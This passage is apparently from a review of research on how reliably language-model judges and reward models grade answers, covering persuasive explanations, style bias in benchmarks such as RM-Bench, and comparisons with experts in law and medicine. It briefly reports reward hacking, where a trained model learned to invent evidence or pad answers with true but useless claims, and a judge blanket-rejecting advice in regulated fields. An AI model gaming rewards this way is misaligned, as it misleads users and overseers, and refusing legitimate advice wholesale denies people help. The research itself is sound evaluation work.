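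The controls suggest that an explanation has to support the particular answer to sway a judge. The mismatched explanations were the same kind of text as the step-by-step ones and about as fluent on a standard automatic measure, yet they made all 14 judges stricter. Empty text made little difference. Together with the results for irrelevant facts in Tu and colleagues' test, these findings suggest that relevance is what mainly sways judges. Fluency may still be necessary, because neither experiment tested relevant arguments in clumsy English.

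When an explanation was attached, judges also accepted 36–39% of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" without one. They accepted 10% of the same answers with the empty text, a rough estimate of how many such verdicts would change anyway.

### Why overall accuracy barely changed

The judges' average accuracy fell only from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, because they accepted more correct answers as well as more wrong ones. Gemma 3 27B's accuracy rose by 2–7 points, although it rejected wrong answers less often, by 8–10 points. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed that the judges were accepting more wrong answers.

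A more lenient criterion produces that pattern. The average change in d′ was close to zero, but the margin of error for plain explanations runs from −0.16 to +0.26, so a modest loss or gain is possible. The judges also had little discriminability to lose, since their average rejection rates without explanations correspond to a d′ of only about 0.5. Before reading DeepSeek's reasoning, Claude and GPT-4o had a d′ of about 2.5 on its short factual answers, which left much more room for the collapse that followed.

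Explanations sometimes misled judges that could answer the question themselves. GPT-5.4 mini wrote deliberately wrong answers to a separate set of 70 easy questions, 93% of which the judges answered correctly. The judges rejected 84% of the wrong answers when shown no explanation and 77% when shown a persuasive one, a smaller drop than on the harder questions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite became about 6 points less likely to reject a wrong answer, even though it answered every question correctly itself.

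JUPE normally shows the final answer and the explanation in separate fields. For six open-weight judges, it also joined the two into one response. A plain explanation then raised the average rating of wrong answers by 23 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 14 in the separate format. Chatbots usually give their answer and reasons in a single piece of text, so the main results may understate the effect in ordinary use.

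### Which judges and subjects were most affected

Adding any of the plausible explanations to wrong answers lowered the rejection rate by about 20 percentage points for open-weight judges, which had up to 32 billion parameters, and by 4–13 points for four of the six proprietary judges. The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers. With a plain explanation, Gemini's rejection rate rose from 61.5% to 67.7% and Luna's from 28.1% to 38.5%.

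These two exceptions seem to have different causes. Gemini 3.1 Pro became very slightly stricter with every explanation, including the empty one, and reacted least of all the judges to the mismatched ones. The content of the explanations apparently had little effect on its judgments. Luna became better at separating right answers from wrong ones, and its d′ rose by 0.50 with plain explanations. But its d′ also rose by 0.29 with the empty text, which contained no information, so the arguments can't explain the whole improvement.

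Luna's resistance didn't carry over to a second set of 120 questions about objects in everyday scenes, with explanations written by Grok 4.6. A plain explanation lowered the share of wrong answers Luna rejected from 75.0% to 70.8%, while Gemini's share fell only from 92.5% to 90.8%. Luna's 10-point gain on the main set may be partly luck, since that set has only 96 wrong answers and the gain amounts to ten verdicts.

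In that second experiment, the researchers also drew a red box on the image around the object the answer named, even if it was the wrong one. Overall, the 12 judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers given with no explanation, 57.5% of those with a plain explanation, and 50.3% of those with both an explanation and a box. The box shows only that the object is in the image, but judges may treat it as evidence for the answer.

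The subject of the question affected the results as well:

| Type of question | Wrong answers rejected, no explanation | Wrong answers rejected, plain explanation | Number of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical images | 36.5% | 27.1% | 47 |
| Charts | 43.8% | 35.6% | 19 |
| Questions that tempt models to describe things not in the image | 50.9% | 30.0% | 30 |

The third group, which the researchers call "hallucination" items, shows the largest fall by far, possibly because an explanation can describe the missing object in convincing detail. The gap between medical images and charts is unreliable because each group has so few wrong answers, and their order reversed with step-by-step explanations.

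### Weak remedies

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* tested five remedies, each a single sentence added to the prompt, on ten of the judges. The results below are for persuasive explanations.

| Added instruction | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no explanation shown | 40.2% | 22.5% |
| None | 24.4% | 11.3% |
| Be conservative in accepting the answer | 30.4% | 14.3% |
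| Determine your own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% |
| The explanation may bias you | 25.3% | 11.7% |
| The explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 11.2% |
| Summarize the explanation first | 24.2% | 11.8% |

The best instruction recovered 6 of the 16 lost points, and solving the question first recovered 3. These gains came mostly from judges rejecting more answers overall, including correct ones. Calculated from the average rates, d′, which measures how well judges distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, stays close to 0.5 in every row, including the first. Gemma 3 12B responded most to the conservative instruction, rejecting 48.5% of wrong answers instead of 25.8%, but its rejection of correct answers also rose from 9.8% to 24.8%. Gemini 3 Flash did benefit from solving the question first, rejecting 37.4% of wrong answers instead of 30.8% and almost no additional correct ones.

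The test of solving first was weak, though. The researchers set the judges' hidden reasoning to the lowest available level and prompted them to output only the letter of their verdict, so the judges had little or no room to work out their own answers. They could also see the candidate answer and its explanation while they worked.

Having judges reason before giving a verdict doesn't guarantee better judgments if they can still see the answer's explanation. When six open-weight judges wrote out their reasoning first, a plain explanation raised their ratings of wrong answers by 11.5 points, compared with 14.1 without the reasoning. But they also rated wrong answers higher before any explanation was added, so their final ratings were higher than without the reasoning. In an earlier study, Ye and colleagues told judges to solve the question step by step before comparing two answers. Most judges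 then agreed more often with the datasets' preferred answers, with gains ranging from 0.7% for GPT-4-Turbo to 7% for GLM-4.

A stricter version would follow the solver model, with the judge answering the question in a separate conversation before seeing the candidate answer. The judges got about 7% of JUPE's easy questions wrong, so this would limit false acceptances on those questions to about 7% if they compared the answers correctly. In the experiment, they accepted 23% of wrong answers with persuasive explanations. The procedure would offer much less protection on the main set, where the judges answered only 52% of the questions correctly.

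Hiding the reasoning is simpler when the final answer can be judged without it. In Tu and colleagues' experiment with DeepSeek's answers, Claude's verdicts were 90% accurate without the reasoning and 56% accurate with it. For the image questions, hiding the explanation would make the judges stricter again, but they would also reject nearly twice as many correct answers as they do with the explanation.

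## Benchmarks of judges and reward models on pairs with a known right answer

In a benchmark, many judges compare the same pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The questions, errors and instructions stay the same, so differences in score come from the judge models. But a low score usually isn't enough to explain why a judge failed.

In a poorly built pair, formatting can also reveal which answer is correct. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) notes that in RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, the correct answer to a maths problem often puts the result in a box, while the wrong one puts it after the label "# Answer". A reward model can score well on such pairs by recognizing the layout.

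### JudgeBench

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) avoided differences in style between writers by taking both answers in each pair from the same model. GPT-4o answered hard questions several times, and the researchers kept the questions it got right at least once and wrong at least once. The benchmark has 350 pairs: 154 on college-level knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on programming. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and got credit for choosing the correct answer both times, or for choosing it once and declaring a tie the other time.

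GPT-4o scored 51% with a plain prompt and 57% when instructed to write its own answer first. A judge that tossed a coin for each verdict would choose the correct answer in both orders only 25% of the time, so the 50% that Tan and colleagues give for random guessing makes GPT-4o look worse than it was. PandaLM, a small model trained to grade, scored 13%, probably because its verdicts often changed with the order of the answers.

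Reward models score each answer separately, so the order of the answers can't affect them, and random guessing would score 50%. The five that Tan and colleagues tested scored 59–64%. The best matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 64%, but Claude had to meet the stricter standard of choosing correctly in both orders.

The subject made a large difference, especially for o3-mini, a model that reasons at length before answering:

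| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7% | 54.1% | 75.0% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3% | 66.3% | 66.1% | 64.3% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 63.0% | 69.4% | 83.9% | 83.3% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 100% |

More reasoning raised o3-mini's score by 20 points on reasoning problems and 17 on programming, but by less than 5 on knowledge questions. A judge can use the extra reasoning to redo a calculation or trace a program, but not to supply a fact it never learned.

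Judges also had particular trouble spotting their own mistakes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 64% on GPT-4o's pairs to 45% on pairs it had written. Claude's pairs were somewhat harder, but GPT-4o scored only 3 points lower on them than on its own. This fits the idea that a judge misses errors it would make itself.

### The standing of current judges

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 judgments. They used JudgeBench, RewardBench and MT-Bench, the set of conversational questions for which Zheng and colleagues had collected expert votes. The table shows 11 of the judges. "Agreement" is the share of verdicts that match the benchmark's label, and κ (kappa) is that share corrected for chance agreement.

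| Judge | JudgeBench agreement | JudgeBench κ | MT-Bench agreement | MT-Bench κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.4% | 0.84 | 84.9% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.6% | 0.88 | 84.8% | 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.0% | 0.78 | 85.1% | 0.48 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 86.4% | 0.72 | 84.6% | 0.46 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.4% | 0.69 | 83.3% | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | 0.61 | 83.6% | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79.1% | 0.55 | 84.5% | 0.49 |
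| GPT-4.1 | 75.1% | 0.49 | 83.0% | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o | 66.7% | 0.31 | 83.2% | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 0.28 | 84.1% | 0.47 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 64.5% | 0.29 | 81.0% | 0.41 |

GPT-4o scores higher here than in 2024 partly because these figures come from one verdict per pair instead of two.

The choice of judge matters far more on JudgeBench, whose labels record which answer is correct, than on MT-Bench, whose labels record which answer people preferred. Agreement with the JudgeBench labels was 67% for GPT-4o, 75% for GPT-4.1 and 81% for GPT-5.4, while all three models had about 83% agreement on MT-Bench. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges by κ on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. A developer who chose a judge for its agreement with human preferences could easily get one that picks the wrong answer in a third of hard pairs.

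The top scores probably overstate how well these judges would catch current models' errors. GPT-4o wrote all the answers in 2024, and its mistakes may be easier to spot than those of a model as strong as the judge. Newer judges may also have seen the questions or pairs in training. Because the two answers in a pair have similar styles, the test doesn't measure whether polish misleads a judge. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly in 96% of these pairs, but in 79% of Yin and colleagues' pairs with invented citations. However, Norman and colleagues switched off the built-in reasoning of seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which may have lowered those models' scores.

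Norman and colleagues also tested whether judges give the same verdict when given the same pair again. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1. Yet it chose the answer in its favored position 69% of the time, even though every pair appeared in both orders. Repeating a test therefore doesn't reveal mistakes that a judge makes every time.

On MT-Bench, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. This fits Lukassen and colleagues' finding that recent models don't reward padding. But MT-Bench doesn't pair long wrong answers with short correct ones, so it can't show whether judges ever prefer a wrong answer because it is longer.

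### Why raw agreement overstates ability

A judge that guesses will agree with some labels by luck. Cohen's κ corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. On JudgeBench, chance agreement is about 50%, so GPT-4o's 66.7% gives a κ of about 0.33, close to the reported 0.31. A judge that recognized the correct answer in a third of the pairs and guessed on the rest would also score about 66.7%.

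On MT-Bench, every judge's agreement is 34–41 points higher than its κ. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement of about one-third, since people could prefer either answer or call a tie. But if chance agreement were one-third, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 85% agreement would give a κ of 0.78, not 0.51.

Ties explain much of the remaining gap. The agreement figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while κ apparently includes them. A κ of 0.51 implies that Gemini matched the human label on about 67% of all pairs. Its 85% agreement is misleading because it omits ties, on which judges do worse, and includes matches that happened by chance.

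In Norman and colleagues' JudgeBench results, agreement exceeds κ by 8 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and by 38 for Llama 3.3 70B, because chance accounts for more of a weaker judge's score. This contradicts their claim that the size of the overstatement depends on the benchmark and not on the judge.

### RM-Bench: the same error in three styles

Neither JudgeBench nor MT-Bench shows what happens when a wrong answer looks better than the correct one. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, tested this on nearly 40 reward models, using pairs they built in three steps:

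1. **Get a correct and a wrong answer.** For general questions, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer and then inserted a factual error, and people checked both versions. For mathematics and programming, GPT-4o answered repeatedly until it had produced one answer that passed an automatic check and one that failed.
2. **Write each answer in three styles.** The original was detailed and had formatting such as headings and bold type. GPT-4o removed the formatting to make a second version and summarized that to make a concise third one.
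3. **Pair every version of the correct answer with every version of the wrong one.** This gives nine pairings:

| | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer detailed and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct answer detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct answer detailed and formatted** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In the hard pairings, the wrong answer has the richer style. A reward model that always favored the richer style, and guessed when the styles matched, would score 100% on easy pairings, 50% on normal ones and 0% on hard ones. Its average would be 50%, the same as random guessing.

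The benchmark also has a safety section, where the correct response is to refuse a harmful request or to answer a harmless one that sounds dangerous.

One question asks what happened to Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer says that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, in which the cat is both alive and dead until somebody looks. The wrong answer says it illustrates quantum entanglement, a link between particles. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave a one-sentence correct answer 4.48 points and the same sentence with "entanglement" 4.47. When the wrong sentence also said that the experiment highlighted "the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics", it scored 4.66, higher than the correct answer.

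In the standard method of training reward models, the difference between two rewards corresponds to a probability of preferring the first answer:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(first reward − second reward))

By this formula, the correct sentence has a 50.2% chance of beating the short wrong one and a 45.5% chance of beating the longer one. Adding the phrase raised the score by 0.19 points, while getting the physics right raised it by about 0.01. A model trained on these scores would gain far more from adding the phrase than from correcting the error.

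### The 2024 results

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the best average in 2024, at 70.1%. It scored 89.0% on easy pairings, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones. On hard pairings, it scored 33.9% on general questions, 28.4% on mathematics and 30.7% on programming, all well below the 50% expected by chance, because it usually picked the answer with the richer style. It must have scored about 93% on hard safety pairings to bring the hard average up to 46.6%.

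The general questions show most clearly how style and knowledge interact, and reward models differed widely on them:

| Reward model | General, easy | General, normal | General, hard | Mathematics, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 94.7% | 80.0% | 33.9% | 28.4% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 86.2% | 75.4% | 52.1% | 43.0% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 92.4% | 73.4% | 23.7% | 67.4% |
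| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 72.9% | 82.7% | 80.3% | 60.0% |

The Skywork model chose the correct answer in 80% of pairings with matching styles, so a lack of knowledge can't explain why it chose the wrong answer in two-thirds of the hard pairings. Yin and colleagues' experiment on prompted judges lacked this baseline.

On general questions, style had almost no effect on the accuracy of SOLAR, a chatbot whose own preferences served as the score. It did slightly better when the correct answer was the plainer one (the hard pairs) than when it was the more polished one (the easy pairs). A high score on the hard pairs alone doesn't prove good judgment, because a reward model that simply preferred short answers would also get one. A good judge also needs a high score on the easy pairs.

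The hard pairings also test more than the effect of polish. On general questions, the concise correct answers averaged 40 tokens (words or parts of words), and the formatted wrong ones averaged 489. The longer answers contain more information, and a reward model trained on general preferences, not on correctness alone, could reasonably score them higher for that.

Nemotron-340B-Reward rates correctness separately from verbosity, but its correctness ratings for right and wrong answers still overlapped heavily in mathematics and programming.

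### What raised the hard score

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a hard score of 93.5%, the highest in the works discussed here. The table compares its models with the 2024 leader and with two reward models from 2026. In *AdaJudge*, Miao, Liang and Du (2026) changed how a reward model combines information from different parts of an answer. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) changed how much each training example counts.

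| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, 2024 | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| The same, with extra corrected pairs | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |
| AdaJudge, Qwen3 8B | 93.5% | 76.8% | 43.0% |
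| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted training | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% |

The main change in Skywork-Reward-V2 was better training data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs and kept 26 million. People checked an initial set, using a search engine for factual claims. Language models then labeled more pairs, guided by similar human-checked examples and focusing on pairs like those the current reward model got wrong. In the last stage, automatic checks filtered the remaining pairs. The best model was also trained on discarded pairs with their labels reversed.

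In smaller experiments, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs brought no real improvement, and filtering with language models alone raised the average score across several benchmarks by 0.1 points. In a separate comparison, labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the average by 0.4 points, while labels from people who also had search engines, other tools and detailed guidelines raised it by 3.2. This suggests that human labels help most when people can check the facts, although the experiment didn't separate the effect of the tools from that of the guidelines.

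The data can't fully explain the differences in hard scores, because the Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion parameters were trained on the same 26 million pairs and still score 16 points apart. A model that resists one kind of polish also may not resist another. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, three of them from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, including one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. All five lost accuracy when the correct answer opened with an expression of doubt.

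The average score can rise even as style bias gets stronger. Miao and colleagues raised a small Phi-3.5 model's average from 58.0% to 59.8%, but its hard score fell from 34.7% to 21.1% while its easy score rose from 79.1% to 92.2%.

### Removing the bias without adding knowledge

Wang, Donoway and Murfet tried to remove style bias without collecting new data. People choose the longer answer in 56–63% of pairs in open preference datasets, according to earlier work they cite, and reward models turn this mild tendency into a strong one. Their method, called patterning, has four steps:

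1. Train a reward model on 74,508 preference pairs.
2. Sample many slightly altered copies of it that still fit the data, and record how well each copy predicts every training pair and how well it does on RM-Bench's easy, normal and hard pairings.
3. Find the training pairs that the copies with better hard scores tend to predict well. Giving these pairs more weight should improve the hard score.
4. Calculate a weight for every pair that should raise the hard score and lower the easy one, then retrain. About 5% of pairs get a negative weight, so the researchers reverse their labels.

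On general questions, the method removed most of the reward model's style bias. The hard score rose from 29.9% to 65.9% and the easy score fell from 90.5% to 65.5%, so the model did about equally well whichever answer had the richer style. But its normal score, on answers with matching styles, barely changed, from 73.2% to 74.3%, so it still missed about a quarter of the errors. Skywork-Reward-V2's better data, by contrast, raised the normal score as well.

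Mathematics improved less, from 21.4% to 35.2% on hard pairings, and programming stayed at about 29%. As a side effect, the easy score on harmless questions that sound dangerous fell from 96.3% to 52.2%, because weakening the preference for long answers also made short refusals more attractive. A version of the method with separate targets for each subject raised the overall hard score by 10 points instead of 14, but reduced scores on the easy pairings less.

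The gains may not carry over fully to other tests, since the weights were calculated from RM-Bench's pairings. On RewardBench 2, which was used to choose settings but not to calculate the weights, accuracy fell from 77.4% to 76.0%. Another method, SteerRM, suppresses a reward model's internal response to formatting without retraining the model. It raised the hard score by up to 10 points in its main tests, and by 13 when its developers used examples from RM-Bench to find what to suppress.

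### What happens when these scores train a model

Few experiments measure factual accuracy before and after training on flawed preferences. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) calls the mismatch between preference labels and facts "critical but underexplored". In its example, a person prefers a confident answer that Australia's capital is Sydney over a bare "Canberra".

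There is better evidence that style preferences carry over from reward models to the language models trained on their scores. Liu, Yao and colleagues compared four reward models with the language models they were used to train. Reward models with higher hard scores on general questions produced language models whose leaderboard results depended less on length and formatting. Across tests of mathematics, reasoning, programming and safety, a reward model's RM-Bench score had a correlation of 0.55 with the trained model's performance. With so few models, that correlation could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and none of the tests measured general factual accuracy.

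Judges may also be less reliable during training than on leaderboards, because training often requires them to compare several answers from the same model, which tend to be similar in quality. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, found that judges' verdicts were roughly 200% more inconsistent when the answers were close in quality. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases. Inconsistent verdicts add noise to the rewards, and a steady preference for polish could then influence the rewards more than the facts do.

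*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives an example in which correcting a factual error in a detailed answer raised the score from a judge used as a training reward by only 0.1. The paper concludes that the judge gave more weight to thorough coverage than to accuracy, but a single example doesn't show how often this happens.

The most direct evidence of harm comes from a 2024 experiment on human preferences by Wen and colleagues, described in *The Policy Cliff* (2025). They trained a language model using a reward model based on human choices. People rated the trained model's answers much more highly, but the answers' correctness stayed the same or fell. The model had learned to invent evidence and make internally consistent but faulty arguments. A language-model judge with the same weaknesses as the human raters could produce the same result, but the experiment didn't test one.

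Rewards designed to improve factual accuracy don't reliably do so either. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reran several such methods and tested the resulting models on 1,000 short factual questions. The untrained model answered 3.4% correctly, and with three of the methods it answered 3.2%. A fourth, FactGRPO, raised the score to 5.2% but greatly lowered the model's score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions. FactGRPO's reward rose with every supported claim, relevant or not, so the model could increase its reward by adding true but useless statements.

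A fall in accuracy after training may not be caused by the judge. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) found more false answers in models after large-scale reinforcement learning or training on long chains of reasoning. It suggests the cause is rewarding only a correct final answer and ignoring the steps that lead to it, which can happen without any preference for polish. To isolate the judge's effect, researchers need to train the same model once on the judge's verdicts and once on the answer key. Yue and Vance made that comparison and found more wrong answers with a lenient judge, but only in small models answering short questions.

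## Expert checks of judges' marks in law, medicine, finance and programming

Most of the tests described so far use questions with one right answer or errors that researchers planted. Legal essays and doctors' letters can go wrong in ways nobody planned. To test how well language-model judges assess such work, researchers have the models grade realistic examples and compare their marks with specialists' marks.

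Comparisons with experts' marks capture natural errors but show less about why a judge missed one. They don't hold polish constant, so if a judge favors longer answers, those answers may be better. Specialists also disagree about what counts as an error, so no judge can always match all of them.

### Programming feedback

In *Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*, an AICET project at the National University of Singapore, 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs from high schools, and each model then judged the feedback from all 14. People checked the feedback from six of the models. The judges were very lenient, accepting on average more than 75% of the incorrect feedback, along with more than 96% of the correct feedback.

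Gemini 2.5 Pro caught more errors but still accepted 46.5% of the incorrect feedback. It also rejected 16.2% of the correct feedback, more than any other judge. Its d′, a measure of how well a judge tells correct feedback from incorrect, is about 1.1, the same as it would be for average rates of exactly 96% and 75%. So Gemini was stricter, but apparently no better at telling the two apart.

A simple calculation suggests why a majority vote barely helped. If 14 judges each caught a quarter of the incorrect feedback independently, a majority would reject a given incorrect piece only about 1% of the time, but at least four would reject it about 48% of the time. Four would almost never reject correct feedback. AICET therefore proposes a "minority veto", which rejects feedback when at least 4 of the 14 judges reject it. Real judges share mistakes, so the true rates will differ.

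AICET measured success by how well the verdicts estimated the share of a model's feedback that was correct. Majority voting reduced the largest error in that estimate from 17.6% to 14.8%, and the veto reduced it to 2.8%. But missed errors and wrongful rejections can cancel out in the estimate, so the 2.8% doesn't show that the veto caught nearly all the incorrect feedback.

Another correction uses human-checked feedback to estimate each judge's error rates and then adjusts for them. In its simplest form, the adjustment is:

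share correct = (share accepted − false acceptance rate) ÷ (acceptance rate for correct feedback − false acceptance rate)

Suppose a judge accepts 96% of correct feedback and 75% of incorrect feedback, and accepts 92% of one model's feedback. The formula gives 0.17 ÷ 0.21, so about 81% of that model's feedback is correct. Because the divisor is small, a one-point error in the share accepted changes the result by almost five points. AICET's version, a regression that uses many judges, had a maximum error of 1.2% after calibration on human-checked feedback from five models, which took about 200 hours of work. It corrects a model's overall score but leaves the judges' individual decisions unchanged, so a student could still receive bad advice that a judge had approved.

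### Law: the same omission, marked 1 and 8

Bar examiners don't always agree either. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three trained examiners and 26 LLM judges grade 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar exam. For each essay, all graders used the same question, official grading rules and official answer.

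Three of the essays reached the right conclusion about a company's dealings with an outsider who had acted in good faith. But they relied on the general rule, Section 1023 of the commercial code, and did not mention Section 1023/1, the exception that is decisive in the official answer. The table gives the marks out of 10.

| Grader | Essay 1 | Essay 2 | Essay 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
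| Examiner B | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Examiner C | 8 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.5 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 5.5 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5.5 | 7 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 8 | 8 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 5.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The grading rules allow 0–1 for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning, 5–6 if the reasoning is acceptable and 7–8 if it is good. They don't specify how to mark an answer that fails to cite the relevant section. On the first essay, examiner A treated the omission as decisive, while B and C gave credit for applying the idea of good faith even though the essay didn't cite the section.

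Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro identified the omission, and all nine of their written justifications mention Section 1023/1. They disagreed with examiner A about how many marks to deduct for it, as did most of the other judges. Of the 26, 22 gave these essays an average of 5 or more. GPT-5.4 Mini regularly identified wrong or incomplete reasoning but gave a high mark because the conclusion was right.

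The judges also agreed with one another more than the examiners did. On Krippendorff's α, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the three large judges scored 0.77 and the examiners 0.36. Without the three disputed essays, the figures were 0.79 and 0.73. A developer who picks the judge closest to the examiners' average will therefore tend to get the lenient reading. The judges' agreement with each other doesn't make that reading correct. The comparison covers only five candidates, so the exact figures could easily change.

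Questions with a more definite answer leave less to dispute. In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) studied South Korean fire-safety regulations, in which one document often relies on another for a definition. One question is how to measure the floor area that determines whether a floor counts as "windowless". The fire-safety decree refers to the Building Act, whose rule is to measure from the centerlines of the walls. A judge given the official answer doesn't need to know that rule.

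A judge given the official answer wrongly accepted 0.9% of all answers and wrongly rejected 10.8%. If 30% of the answers were wrong, for example, it would have accepted 3% of those wrong answers. It still erred mostly toward strictness, the opposite of the programming judges.

### Financial advice: consistency without a standard

No specialist marked the responses in Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*. The researchers compared GPT-4o-mini's responses to two sets of requests: 300 involved automated decisions or advice in regulated fields such as finance, and 56 concerned violence, crime and similar harms. Six LLM judges, given no reference answer, then answered yes or no to questions such as whether a response was safe and whether it gave warnings.

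Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured consistency by translating each exchange into five languages and checking whether a judge's verdict stayed the same. On the safety question, agreement (α) ranged from 0.09 to 0.58 for the advice and from 0.37 to 0.80 for the overt harms. Raw agreement on the advice was higher, at 80–100%, mostly because judges gave nearly every response the same verdict.

When GPT-4o-mini graded its own advice, it gave the same safety verdict every time in all six languages. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice unsafe. Its reason was that a language model shouldn't advise people in regulated fields at all, which applies whether or not the advice contains a mistake.

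Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that judges are poor at identifying unsafe advice, but their data support only the claim that judges are inconsistent about it. Without expert labels, nobody can tell which verdicts were right. The responses about violence were also mostly refusals or standard disclaimers, which are easier to classify than several paragraphs of financial advice.

### Medicine: clinicians against judges

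Several teams have compared language-model judges with clinicians, with very different results. In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight judges on German hospital documents that experts had already marked. In one task, the judges looked for harmful errors in letters to cancer patients. The best judge, a version of Qwen3-235B, missed 10% of the major and critical errors, and the worst, MedGemma 27B, missed 87%.

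Qwen's miss rate was low partly because it marked strictly. It raised so many false alarms that its chance-corrected agreement with the experts was the lowest of any judge on that task, at 0.52. With the same prompt, a version of the model that reasons at length raised fewer false alarms but missed 38% of the errors.

The same team found signs that judges favor models' writing style. When experts compared discharge summaries, they preferred the human-written one 84.6% of the time and the model-written one 7.4% of the time. The judge gpt-oss-120b chose the model-written one 33.7% of the time. All six judges leaned toward model-written text, and most had a stronger lean than the model that wrote it, so simple self-preference doesn't explain the pattern. Pakull and colleagues attribute it to surface features common in model writing. That would be an effect of polish, but the summaries also differed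 in content.

Judges also rated accuracy too highly. On a five-point scale, gpt-oss-120b scored the accuracy of report summaries an average of 0.66 points higher than the experts did.

Not all judges are lenient, though. Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, had five language-model judges and six clinicians rate answers to questions from Rwandan community health workers. Gemini 2.5 Pro was much more lenient than the clinicians, and GPT-5 was much harsher. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the clinicians overall but matched them on only four of eleven criteria.

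Williams and colleagues also measured how ratings changed with length. For each standard deviation of extra length, the odds of a higher rating rose by 20% for the clinicians and GPT-5, but were 2.6 times as high for Claude and 3.4 times as high for Gemini. The longer answers may have been better, but the clinicians read the same answers and rewarded length much less than Claude and Gemini did. The clinicians' marks weren't a neutral standard, though, because they strongly favored human-written answers.

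Judges can also be lenient toward answers that express too little uncertainty. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four judges and two clinicians decided whether 50 answers expressed enough uncertainty. GPT-5.5 accepted 16 answers that the stricter clinician rejected, and rejected only one that this clinician accepted. Grok had the most even split, at 10 and 4. The two clinicians agreed on only 74% of the answers.

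Agreement can be much higher when everyone applies the same definitions. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* describes a judge for answers to patients' questions about surgery. The judge and the physicians used a shared scheme to sort the answers into four categories, and they agreed 93.1% of the time (κ = 0.85).

### Medicine: errors put into answers and records

Other teams planted clinical errors in answers so they would know what the judge should find. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a model inserted one of 13 kinds of error into answers from OpenAI's o3, and both versions were scored with the rubrics of three medical benchmarks. Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, examined 117 pairs. In 80% of their reviews, they thought the error would change a diagnosis or a patient's care.

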